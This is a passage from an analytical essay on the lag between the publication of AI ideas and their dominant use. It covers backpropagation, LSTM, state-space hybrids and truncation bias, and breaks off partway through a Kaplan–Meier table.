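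In 2014, Alex Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind introduced the neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory table that it could read and write. To read, the network produced a key, compared it with every row, and averaged the rows, giving more weight to closer matches. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, it could copy sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. A successor in 2016 could plan routes on the London Underground. Both were hard to train, and neither became the standard choice for any task. But one of their main operations, looking things up by matching keys, is also how attention works. Other researchers had developed attention separately for translation, and it became part of every transformer.

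Three ideas are far too few to estimate w, and they are an unrepresentative sample of failures. Forecasters remember them because famous laboratories published them. A typical failed idea appeared in a paper that hardly anyone read, just as hardly anyone read Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis in its early years. So w is probably lower than any list of well-known ideas suggests.

### Mamba and the hybrids

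State-space models are still undecided. They go back to the LSTM's approach of carrying a memory of fixed size from one step to the next. The design that started the current wave, S4, appeared in 2021. Albert Gu and Tri Dao followed it in December 2023 with Mamba, which made the idea competitive for language. In its simplest form the memory, h, follows

h(t) = a(t) × h(t − 1) + b(t) × u(t)

y(t) = c(t) × h(t)

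Here u(t) is the new input and y(t) is the output. The values a, b and c determine how much old memory the layer keeps, how much of the input it adds, and how it reads the result. Suppose an input of 1 enters at step 2, when b is 1. If a is 0.9 at step 3 and 0.5 at step 4, 0.45 of that input remains in memory at step 4. The network computes a, b and c from the current input, so it can learn to keep a name and ignore a filler word. Unlike an LSTM's gates, these values do not depend on the layer's previous output, so the layer can process a long passage largely in parallel during training.

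A transformer writing a long answer stores the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory use keeps growing. Mamba's memory stays the same size, but it blends the earlier tokens together, so the model can't look one up exactly. Developers have therefore built hybrids, in which most layers have a fixed-size memory and the rest use attention.

Tan and colleagues classified 58 language model releases by design. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, but nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 were, as were 17 of the 27 from 2026. These counts overstate the rise of state-space models because they include models that only combine full attention with forms of attention that need less compute, such as attention to nearby words. Five of the 11 strong open models have layers with a fixed-size memory.

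Those five use linear attention rather than Mamba itself. Research on linear attention started from the transformer and arrived at a kind of memory similar to Mamba's. The largest of the five is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion adjustable values, and according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 use ordinary attention in compressed form. NVIDIA is the most prominent user of Mamba, and its largest Mamba hybrid, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion adjustable values.

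Some developers have committed to hybrids and others have backed away. Alibaba first tried one in a side branch of its Qwen models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) notes that Qwen3.5 brought the design into the main line in February. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, began with a linear-attention hybrid, returned to full attention, and then adopted a mixture of full and sparse attention. K2-Horizon uses full attention in every layer, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) ranks it first or second among open models on most coding and tool-use tests.

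All 11 models kept some form of attention. Matching transformers without it is still difficult, although the gap is narrowing. In *Attention to Mamba* (2026), Moudgil, Huang and colleagues trained a Mamba model with no attention to imitate a transformer with about a billion parameters. Its perplexity was close to the transformer's (14.01 versus 13.86), but it did worse on some other tests. New hybrids keep appearing, most recently the five small models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026). Fixed-size memory may well become a standard part of LLMs, but five years after S4, state-space models are still not the default for any major language task.

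### Components and paradigms

Mamba and mixture of experts are components. A developer adopts a component by swapping one part of the network or adding one stage of training, and keeps nearly everything else in the existing training system. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, NVIDIA replaced the standard feed-forward layers of an earlier hybrid with mixture-of-experts layers. A paradigm replaces the system itself, as deep convolutional networks did when they made hand-crafted image features unnecessary.

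Components should spread faster, because a company can test one against the old part in a system it already understands. It can also reuse work done for the old part, which is why Moudgil and colleagues started from a trained transformer. A component can also outlast the system that first used it. Shazeer and colleagues put their layer into LSTM networks a few months before the transformer appeared, and Shazeer and others moved it into transformers as these replaced LSTMs over the next few years.

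Among the ideas that became dominant, the median full lag is five years for components and 22 years for paradigms. This seems at first to suggest that only components had short lags. If so, we could infer little from those lags about a successor to LLMs, which would be a paradigm.

LLMs also fit the pattern if the lag is counted from the start of the paradigm rather than from one of its components. The usual figure of five years counts from the transformer, which replaced one part of a translation system. The paradigm is training a neural network to predict the next word. In 2000, Yoshua Bengio, Réjean Ducharme and Pascal Vincent presented a network that did this, 22 years before ChatGPT.

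How long an idea took to reach scale tracks when it was first published more closely than whether it was a component or a paradigm. The successful ideas first published by 2000 all took at least 19 years, including mixture of experts, which is now a component, while those first published since 2014 took seven years or less, including GANs and diffusion models. Those two were paradigms, at least for generating images, because they changed what the network learned to do. They also reused the convolutional networks, graphics cards and training methods that had become standard after AlexNet.

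Short lags therefore occur for new paradigms as well as for components. A new paradigm can rise in three to seven years when most of the equipment already exists, although the example here, image generation, is a much narrower task than general intellectual work. The evidence that an idea's age affects its lag is weakened by truncation, since a slow idea from 2015 could not have reached scale yet. The split between the two groups also depends on the dates used. If learning from human preferences began in 2011, its lag of 12 years falls between them.

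After the turning point, the kind of idea seems to make little difference to how quickly it becomes dominant. Every winner except backpropagation and mixture of experts did so within one or two years of its turning-point result.

The table lists all the cases and their lags in years. It leaves out AlphaGo, which did not grow out of deep Q-learning. Some labels are debatable. For instance, LSTM counts as a paradigm because it replaced phrase tables in translation, although it is only a component of a neural network.

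| Idea and task | First publication | Turning point | Dominant use | Full lag | Turning-point lag | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, image recognition | 1970 | 1986 | 2012 | 42 | 26 | Paradigm |
| Convolutional networks, image recognition | 1980 | 2012 | 2014 | 34 | 2 | Paradigm |
| Q-learning, Atari research | 1989 | 2013 | 2015 | 26 | 2 | Paradigm |
| Mixture of experts, large open LLMs | 1991 | 2017 | 2025 | 34 | 8 | Component |
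| LSTM, machine translation | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 | 19 | 2 | Paradigm |
| Next-word prediction by neural networks, general assistants | 2000 | 2020 | 2022 | 22 | 2 | Paradigm |
| GANs, image generation | 2014 | 2015 | 2017, until about 2022 | 3 | 2 | Paradigm |
| Diffusion models, image generation | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 7 | 2 | Paradigm |
| Transformer, machine translation | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2 | 2 | Component |
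| Transformer, general assistants | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 5 | 2 | Component |
| Learning from human preferences, chatbots | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 | 6 | 1 | Component |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, LLMs | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 3 | 1 | Component |
| Capsule networks, image recognition | 2011 | None | Never | n/a | n/a | Component |
| Neural Turing machines, learning procedures | 2014 | None | Never | n/a | n/a | Component |
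| State-space models, language | 2021 | 2023 | Not yet | 5 so far | 3 so far | Component |

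## What delayed the early ideas

Backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTM each took at least 19 years to become dominant. Researchers usually blame slow computers, small datasets, poor training techniques, or a lack of belief and money. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton mainly blamed computers and data, saying that the computers of the 1990s were thousands of times too slow and the labeled datasets hundreds of times too small. Researchers also started deep networks with weights that were too small, so the error signal died out on its way back through the layers. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo give another version of Hinton's list, with datasets thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow.

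A shortage of computing power and data explains most of the delay after 1986, but almost none of the delay in the previous 16 years, when backpropagation was already in print. This explanation suits Hinton, who had defended neural networks for decades, because it implies no flaw in the idea itself, but most of it is consistent with the figures.

### Old algorithms and new datasets

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that data was the main constraint. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, his short essay for the website Edge, lists six famous advances and gives the ages of the algorithm and dataset behind each.

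| Advance | Algorithm | Age | Dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
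| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari program, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | More than 50 Atari games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The essay's average ages, about 18 years for the algorithms and under three for the datasets, are correct, since the totals are 109 and 16 years. Wissner-Gross suggested that good published algorithms often go unused until somebody builds the right dataset.

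Six hand-picked cases are weak evidence, and some of the dates favor the essay's argument. The essay dates most datasets from the year they became available, but it dates Watson's documents from a 2010 update, even though two of their sources, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, began in 2001 and 1971. It dates every algorithm from its first publication, although most of the advances used a later variant. If we dated the variants instead, GoogLeNet's network would be new in 2014 and the Atari program's method would be two years old.

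A result may also use a new dataset without having been delayed by the lack of one, because new results tend to use new equipment of every kind. The graphics cards that trained AlexNet, for example, went on sale in late 2010, less than two years before the 2012 ImageNet contest, so their newness would equally suggest that their absence had caused the delay.

Progress in methods could also lead to new datasets, if researchers build a dataset because they think a method is nearly ready for it. The Atari collection is consistent with this, since its makers designed it to test programs that learn. It is also hardly a dataset, because the program produces its own data by playing.

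ImageNet is the best evidence for Wissner-Gross's view, because Fei-Fei Li did not build it with neural networks in mind. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li recalled in an interview that Understanding AI quotes. ImageNet would have been hard to build much earlier, because collecting and labeling that many photographs would have been hugely expensive before web image search and Mechanical Turk. Data was therefore a constraint on recognizing photographs until about 2009, but not the only one, because support vector machines gained little from the same photographs.

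Wissner-Gross also guessed that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardized exams within a few years, given the right training data. LLMs did pass such exams, but they used far more computation and the transformer, which came out a year after the essay. According to Epoch AI's table of training runs, training GPT-4 took about 11,000 times as much computation as training the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

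### The 1989 digit reader with modern techniques

In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 zip-code network to see how much 33 years of research would improve it. The original digits are probably lost, so Karpathy took images from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and shrank them to the same 16 by 16 pixels. He kept the training and test sets the same size as in 1989.

Training the copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop's ordinary processor. Training the original took three days on a workstation, nearly 3,000 times as long. A graphics chip built for data centers was slower than the laptop, probably because the network is too small to use the chip's full capacity. The copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

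Karpathy then added modern techniques, keeping each one as the next went in:

1. The 1989 network had a target of 1 or −1 for each output and measured error by the squared difference. Karpathy had it output probabilities instead, and penalized it for giving the right digit a low one. The network now got every training digit right, but it was memorizing them, and test errors rose to 87.
2. A newer training procedure, AdamW, chooses a separate step size for each weight. Errors fell to 72.
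3. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel made memorizing harder. With 60 passes through the data instead of 23, errors fell to 43.
4. Dropout and the function max(0, x), both of which AlexNet had used, brought errors down to 32 after 80 passes.

Together these changes removed about 60% of the errors. The largest improvement came from shifting the images, which requires no theory that LeCun's team lacked. But Karpathy estimates that with the extra passes, training would have taken almost 12 days in 1989 instead of three.

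More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits and otherwise the 1989 method, the network made 54 errors, and adding the modern techniques reduced that to 24. Training on the larger set would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation, because Karpathy made 100 passes through it, showing the network 5 million digits, compared with about 168,000 in the original run.

Karpathy ran out of easy improvements at that point. A small transformer for images did no better than the convolutional network. Further gains would probably have needed a larger network, and Karpathy concluded that a time traveler to 1989 would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. Many later techniques, such as connections that skip over layers, help mainly in networks far larger than this one, so researchers with 1989 computers had little use for them and were unlikely to discover them.

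The experiment covers only digits, which neural networks could already read well enough for commercial use. It doesn't show how much the same techniques would have helped with photographs in 1989, because nobody could then train a network large enough to test them.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

In 2010, a team in Switzerland ran a better test of computing power by training a much larger network with an old method. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes networks of ordinary fully connected layers that started from small random weights, without convolution or layer-by-layer pretraining. Many researchers thought that vanishing gradients ruled out such networks, but Cireşan and colleagues suspected that the networks just needed more training.

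The best network that Cireşan and colleagues trained had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It misread 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%, from a convolutional network with pretraining. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card. An ordinary processor of the time ran backpropagation about 40 times slower, so the same run would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so the run would have taken about ten years then.

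The record depended on altered training images as well as computing power. Before every pass, the program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The warping came from Simard, Steinkraus and Platt's *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, which called getting the largest possible training set the most important practice. But their fully connected network, with a single hidden layer of 800 units, had an error rate of 0.70% in 2003. Making the network much larger and deeper seems to have halved that.

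The result also weakens the part of Hinton's explanation about starting weights. Careful starting weights make training faster and more reliable, but a network with plain random ones set a record when trained on a fast enough computer. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than in algorithms.

### How long the computers should have taken

If computing power was the main constraint, we can ask how long ordinary growth would have taken to close the gap between the 1989 digit reader and AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule for counting the operations in a training run:

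training compute = 3 × operations to process one example × examples × passes

The factor of 3 accounts for the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The 1989 network needed about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions per digit, or 128,000 operations. Its 23 passes through 7,291 digits add up to 167,693 examples, so the total is about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is 7.3 million times as much, or 23 doublings.

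*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how quickly training compute grew, using 123 notable systems. Before 2010 it doubled about every 20 months, close to the usual rate at which computer chips improved. At that pace, the 23 doublings between the 1989 digit reader and AlexNet would have taken 38 years, putting AlexNet in about 2027. They took 23 years, and AlexNet arrived in 2012.

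Both inputs are uncertain. The doubling time is estimated from only 19 systems from before 2010, with a plausible range of 17 to 29 months. The main estimate is 21.3 months, or 19.6 if the period runs to 2011, and the paper's conclusion gives 18. Epoch AI's table has a much higher figure for the 1989 run, 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP, but the lower figure is probably more accurate because it follows directly from the network's design.

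| Compute for the 1989 run | Doublings to AlexNet | Years at 17 months each | Years at 20 months | Years at 29 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 22.8 | 32 | 38 | 55 |
| 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP | 18.3 | 26 | 30 | 44 |

Every combination gives more than 23 years, so AlexNet came early by this measure. This is partly because growth sped up near the end, with training compute doubling about every six months after 2010, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Including that faster growth, compute doubled about 18 times between the end of 1989 and AlexNet, still five short of the 23 doublings needed under the lower figure.

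The remaining difference suggests that the digit reader was a small run for its time, and other entries in Epoch AI's table support this. LeNet-5 took 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP to train in 1998. Two years later, the neural language model by Bengio and colleagues took 6.3 × 10¹⁵, over 2,000 times as much. Starting from that run, ordinary growth reaches AlexNet's level in early 2011, close to AlexNet's actual date of 2012. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, and the rougher ones by a factor of 30, but LeNet-5 clearly used far less computation than a laboratory could have obtained. More computation would have done little for a network that read small pictures of digits. Researchers would have needed far more labeled photographs before a much larger network was worth training.

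By 2007, a large company could afford as much computation as AlexNet later used in training. Epoch AI lists two language models from that June that used more, one on 400 processors and the other on 1,500. But those models mainly counted how often sequences of words occurred, which is easy to divide among many machines. Machines training a neural network together have to exchange results constantly, and Cireşan and colleagues point out that communication delays between computers in a cluster made this hard.

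The same calculation for LSTM gives a similar gap. Its original experiments used about 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP in 1997, and the 2014 translator used 5.6 × 10¹⁹. That increase is 21 doublings, which would have taken 35 years at the old pace but took 17.

Better technique can make up for some missing computation. Epoch AI attributes about 45% of progress on ImageNet to more computation, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data, and finds that most of the better algorithms helped by reducing the computation needed. It also cites a 2020 study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that later techniques had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. At 20 months per doubling, computation takes about nine years to grow that much. Researchers who knew those techniques in advance would therefore have had enough computation to match AlexNet in about 2003, but they would still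 have had to wait until 2009 for ImageNet's photographs.

### The hardware lottery

The kind of computer available mattered as well as its speed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example of an idea that lost this lottery for decades.

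Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another and fetch their data through a narrow channel to memory. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which means doing many simple operations at once. Researchers knew in the early 1980s that they needed parallel hardware. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the following years, but none lasted. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that a specialized chip could soon fall behind, and too few people wanted one to pay for its development. (By 2019, a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to produce.)

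Chips built for video games happened to solve this problem. Drawing a scene, like running a neural network, takes many simple operations at once, and millions of players were willing to pay for chips that did this well. At first, programmers had to write other calculations as graphics operations to run them on these chips, but in 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs. Hooker illustrates the difference with two networks that learned to recognize cats. Google's used 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and another team's used two processor cores and four graphics chips a year later.

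The 40-fold speedup that Cireşan and colleagues measured with graphics cards is 5.3 doublings, or about nine years of ordinary progress. Understanding AI puts AlexNet's speedup in the hundreds. If it was 200-fold, the graphics cards saved nearly 13 years.

The lack of a suitable chip explains a large part of the delay, but having one in the 1980s would not have been enough, because even the right kind of computer needed decades of improvement. Thinking Machines sold a massively parallel computer, the Connection Machine, from the middle of that decade. In a Web of Stories interview about the company, the speaker recalls that some people used it for neural networks, but that it was still "thousands of times too slow".

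Hooker extends the argument to software. Most AI researchers of the 1980s worked in Lisp and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. A determined team could get around this, as LeCun's did when it wrote the 1989 network in Lisp using a simulator that LeCun and Léon Bottou had built.

The hardware lottery may also have held back some ideas that never succeeded. Hooker says that capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics chips. By contrast, Hinton says in an interview with Radical Ventures that transformers worked much better than recurrent networks "on our current computers". Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers try to influence which chips companies build, but the neural network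 researchers of the 1980s tried this with little success.

### Neglect

Lack of belief is harder to test as a cause of delay, because researchers with poor results had good reason to doubt their methods. We can learn most from periods when the resources were sufficient but nobody used them.

From Linnainmaa's thesis in 1970 until the famous experiments of 1986, backpropagation lacked only people who knew about it and wanted to use it on neural networks. Epoch AI puts the computation for these experiments at 6.7 × 10⁸ FLOP, slightly less than the 7.2 × 10⁸ it gives for a 1960 perceptron, an early neural network. A computer from before the thesis could therefore have run the 1986 experiments. The training data was no obstacle either, since it consisted of rows of six inputs and two invented family trees.

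Hinton recalls in the 2012 lecture that he, Rumelhart and Williams, who later made backpropagation famous, tried it in the early 1980s and gave up because it worked badly on their first problem. He went back to it in 1985 and found that it worked pretty well.

The neglect of backpropagation probably held back convolutional networks as well. Fukushima's 1980 network learned without labels, and LeCun's team did not train a similar one with backpropagation until 1989, although the method had been available the whole time.

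After 1986, the neglect of neural networks looks more like a result of the shortages than a separate cause of the delay. Many researchers knew about neural networks, tried them on harder problems and were disappointed. In 1995, Larry Jackel, who ran a research group at Bell Labs, made two bets with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked so well, and Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton says both were wrong, because the real limitation was practical.

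By 2009, researchers had the programmable graphics cards, the ImageNet dataset, and the twenty-year-old network design needed to build AlexNet. AlexNet followed in 2012, so disbelief can explain at most about the last three years of the delay. Lack of money can hardly explain even those, because the network was trained on two cards made for video games. Nvidia did little to speed things up. In 2009, it refused to give Hinton a free card after he had told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy its cards.

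Disbelief may have caused more delay indirectly. If vision researchers had expected large networks to work, somebody might have paid for a large collection of photographs sooner. Li's lab spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances" to finish ImageNet. But more enthusiasm could not have produced ImageNet much earlier, because the web had too few photographs in the 1990s and Mechanical Turk opened only in 2005.

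### What the three delays have in common

The table divides each full lag by its most likely main cause. The boundaries are rough, because several causes usually operated at once.

| Idea | Period | Years | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970–1986 | 16 | Neglect |
| Backpropagation | 1986–2012 | 26 | Too little computing power and data |
| Convolutional networks | 1980–1989 | 9 | No good training method in use |
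| Convolutional networks | 1989–2012 | 23 | Too little computing power and data |
| Convolutional networks | 2012–2014 | 2 | Time for the field to switch |
| LSTM | 1997–2014 | 17 | Mainly too little computing power |
| LSTM | 2014–2016 | 2 | Time for the field to switch |

The shortage of computing power and data accounts for 66 of the 95 years. Most of those 66 years are a single delay, from the late 1980s to the early 2010s, counted once for each of three ideas that depended on the same computers. The other 29 years had mostly unrelated causes, except that the neglect of backpropagation also slowed convolutional networks.

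Data was less of a problem for LSTM than for image recognition. Google already had 1.8 trillion tokens of text for its translation system in 2005, although an LSTM translator also needed sentences paired with their translations, which were scarcer.

The order in which neural networks succeeded at different tasks also suggests that limited computing power held them back. They were reading checks in 1996, recognizing photographs in 2012 and translating competitively in 2014. LeNet-5, the check reader, needed about 10¹² FLOP, while AlexNet needed about 10¹⁷ to recognize photographs and the LSTM translator needed nearly 10²⁰. Growing confidence in neural networks probably sped up the last step. AlexNet's success had led companies such as Google to spend money on them, and the translator used over 100 times as much computation as AlexNet only two years later.

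## Whether the lags are getting shorter

New ideas in AI seem to reach scale much faster than they used to. The full lags of the successful ideas published from 1970 (backpropagation) to 2000 (next-word prediction) are, in order of publication, 42, 34, 26, 34, 19 and 22 years, an average of about 30. For those published from 2014 (GANs) to 2022 (reinforcement learning for reasoning), the lags are 3, 7, 5 (the transformer's lag to ChatGPT), 6 and 3 years, an average of about 5. A forecaster who simply extended this trend would expect a successor published in 2027 to take over almost at once.

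Some of the speedup is probably real, but the recent lags would look about this short even if nothing had changed.

### A list that has room only for quick winners

A list of successes compiled in 2026 will make recent lags look short whatever the true pace, a bias called truncation. An idea published in 2017 can be on the list only if its lag was nine years or less, and one that takes 20 years can't be added until 2037. An idea from 1986 could have taken up to 40 years and still be included.

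Truncation biases estimates in other fields too. Early in an epidemic, doctors mostly learn of an infection once the patient has symptoms, so people who caught the disease recently and will fall ill slowly are missing from the records. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) estimates the average time from infection to symptoms from 65 early COVID-19 cases, getting 3.49 days without correcting for truncation and 4.69 days with the correction. A cutoff in the data can also make a trend appear over decades. *Is there a secular decline in disruptive patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) attributes 88% of a widely reported decline in groundbreaking patents to truncation.

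To see how large the effect could be for AI, suppose that nothing has changed since 1970. Every successful idea draws its lag from the same exponential distribution with a mean of 15 years, so an idea that is still waiting always has the same chance of breaking through in the next year, however long it has waited. Let T be the number of years since publication. The share of ideas whose lag is over by now is 1 − e^(−T/15). The rest have already waited T years and will wait another 15 on average, so their mean lag is T + 15. The two groups together must average 15, which gives

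mean observed lag = 15 − T/(e^(T/15) − 1)

For 2017, T is 9 and e^(0.6) is about 1.82, so the mean observed lag is 15 − 9/0.82, or about 4.1 years.

| Year of publication | Years since then | Share of eventual winners visible by 2026 | Mean lag of the visible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 40 | 93% | 12.0 |
| 1997 | 29 | 86% | 10.1 |
| 2013 | 13 | 58% | 5.6 |
| 2017 | 9 | 45% | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 4 | 23% | 1.9 |

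The observed lag falls by two thirds between 1986 and 2017, even though the true average stays at 15 years. Given the publication dates of the five recent winners, the formula predicts an average lag of 4.0 years. Their actual average was 4.8 years, slightly longer than expected without any speedup.

The assumed mean of 15 years hardly matters for recent ideas. If the true mean were 30 years, the visible ideas from 2017 would have an average lag of 4.3 years instead of 4.1. For any long mean, the lags that fit inside a nine-year window average a little under half its length. The average lag of recent winners is therefore very weak evidence of how long ideas now take to reach scale.

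Truncation doesn't explain the early lags, though. If the mean lag had always been 15 years, the visible ideas from before 2000 should average 10 to 14 years, and some should have succeeded within five, but the shortest lag among them is 19 years.

Wissner-Gross's essay for Edge covers six advances from 1994 to 2015. In chronological order of the advances, the algorithms behind them were 10, 14, 17, 20, 25 and 23 years old. The ages rise because all six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, so a later advance nearly always had an older algorithm behind it. The rise therefore doesn't show that ideas were taking longer to succeed.

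Sorting by year of success avoids truncation but introduces another bias. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that recently infected people are overrepresented in data from a growing epidemic, which makes delays look short. AI research has grown enormously, so young ideas will likewise make up a large share of recent successes.

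### Four lags with the same ending

Four of the six long lags ended between 2012 and 2016, when cheap graphics cards and large datasets had just become available. The effect went well beyond AI research. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) found 4.9 million scientific papers that mentioned at least one of 255 machine learning techniques in their titles or abstracts. The share of such papers jumped around 2015, most strongly in the physical sciences but noticeably in other fields too.

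If a single event in 2014 had made all four ideas practical at once, each idea's lag would be 2014 minus its year of publication.

| Idea | First publication | Lag if everything waited for 2014 | Actual full lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 44 | 42 |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 34 | 34 |
| Q-learning | 1989 | 25 | 26 |
| LSTM | 1997 | 17 | 19 |

This crude rule is never wrong by more than two years. It also explains why the lags fall from 42 to 19 years within the early group. If two ideas need the same computers, the one published ten years later will have a lag ten years shorter, whether or not the field is getting faster. As evidence about pace, the four cases are closer to one observation, which is that computers and data became good enough for deep learning in the early 2010s.

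The recent short lags are not independent of one another either. All five ideas appeared after the graphics cards and benefited from the same boom in spending. At the pace Sevilla and colleagues estimated for the years before 2010, one doubling every 20 months, training compute grew about 40-fold in nine years. At the later pace of one doubling every six months, it grew about 260,000-fold in the same time, which would have taken 30 years at the old pace. From late 2015, a few companies also trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time.

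Faster growth in compute is the best reason to think that part of the speedup is real. An idea published in 2015 got the increase in compute it needed much sooner than an idea published in 1985 that needed the same increase. But this one cause helped several ideas, so five short lags don't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

### Different kinds of idea

Part of the fall in lags may come from comparing large changes with small ones, since five of the six early winners are paradigms and three of the five recent ones are components.

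*New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists a similar mix of landmarks: multilayer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, learning from human preferences in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and then 2, but Alexander himself argues that the time between advances usually stays about constant as a field attracts more researchers. The last two entries are additions to LLMs, and an equally detailed list of advances from the 1980s would have added several entries between 1967 and 2010.

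If we compare only paradigms, the lags still get shorter, but we have just two recent cases, GANs and diffusion models, and both are methods for the same task.

### Dominant within nine years or not

A fairer comparison gives every idea the same amount of time, by asking whether it became dominant within nine years of publication. It includes ideas that never succeeded. The recent group has to stop at 2017, because ideas published later have not yet had nine years.

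That rule excludes reinforcement learning for reasoning, from 2022, even though it has already succeeded. It is still unclear whether state-space models, from 2021, will succeed, and including recent ideas only if they have succeeded would reintroduce truncation.

The early group should also include methods that caught on quickly in the 1990s but later gave way to deep learning. These are easy to leave out because lists made today contain old ideas that are still in use. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, names a leading technique for each decade, including Bayesian networks (diagrams of which events make others more likely, with probabilities attached) in the 1990s and support vector machines in the 2000s. Both belong in the early group, since the recent group includes GANs even though diffusion has replaced them.

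| Idea | First publication | Dominant within nine years? |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | No |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | No |
| Bayesian networks | 1985 | Yes, by a loose standard |
| Q-learning | 1989 | No |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | No |
| Support vector machines | 1992 | Yes, narrowly |
| LSTM | 1997 | No |
| GANs | 2014 | Yes |
| Neural Turing machines | 2014 | No |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | Yes |
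| Transformer | 2017 | Yes |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | Yes |
| Capsule networks, improved version | 2017 | No |

This comparison uses the 2017 version of capsule networks because the original 2011 proposal falls between the two groups. Next-word prediction, from 2000, is slightly too late for the early group, where it would have been another "no".

Without the two additions, none of the five early ideas passes the test, compared with four of the six recent ones. That difference is fairly striking, because if the four passes had fallen at random among the 11 ideas, all of them would have landed in the recent group only about 5% of the time. Adding the two old methods, which most lists leave out, makes the difference unremarkable. Two of the seven early ideas then pass, compared with four of the six recent ones, and chance alone would give the recent group at least four of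 the six passes about 21% of the time.

Several of the answers are also disputable. Hao's decades are a rough guide to dominance, and the article's data show several methods competing steadily throughout the 1990s and 2000s. Support vector machines pass only if we count from 1992, when they could first draw curved boundaries, because the straight-line version dates from the 1960s. Backpropagation would pass if we counted from the 1986 *Nature* paper and asked only about training neural networks, where it was the most popular method a year later.

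The test also covers only ideas that people still remember. Including the thousands of forgotten papers from each period would push both success rates close to zero.

### Using the cases that are not finished

The nine-year test leaves out everything from after 2017 and treats a lag of three years the same as one of seven. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, avoids both problems.

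The method handles waits that may still be going on when the study ends. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to programs that solve logic problems. Some runs finish, so their times are known. Others are censored, meaning the researchers stopped them early and know only that the program was still working at that point. Leaving out the censored runs would make the program look faster than it is, because they tend to be the slow ones. Treating the stopping time as the finishing time would have the same effect.

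Survival analysis instead counts each case for as long as it has been observed. State-space models, for example, have gone five years without becoming dominant. That is evidence only about the first five years after publication, so the calculation includes them up to year five and drops them afterward.

The usual formula is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each age when at least one idea becomes dominant, it multiplies the share still waiting by

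1 − d/n

where n is the number of ideas that have waited at least that long and d is the number that become dominant at that age. The six recent ideas from the nine-year test, together with reinforcement learning for reasoning and state-space models, make eight.

| Years since publication | Ideas still waiting (n) | Newly dominant (d) | Share still waiting afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 (GANs, reasoning) | 75% |
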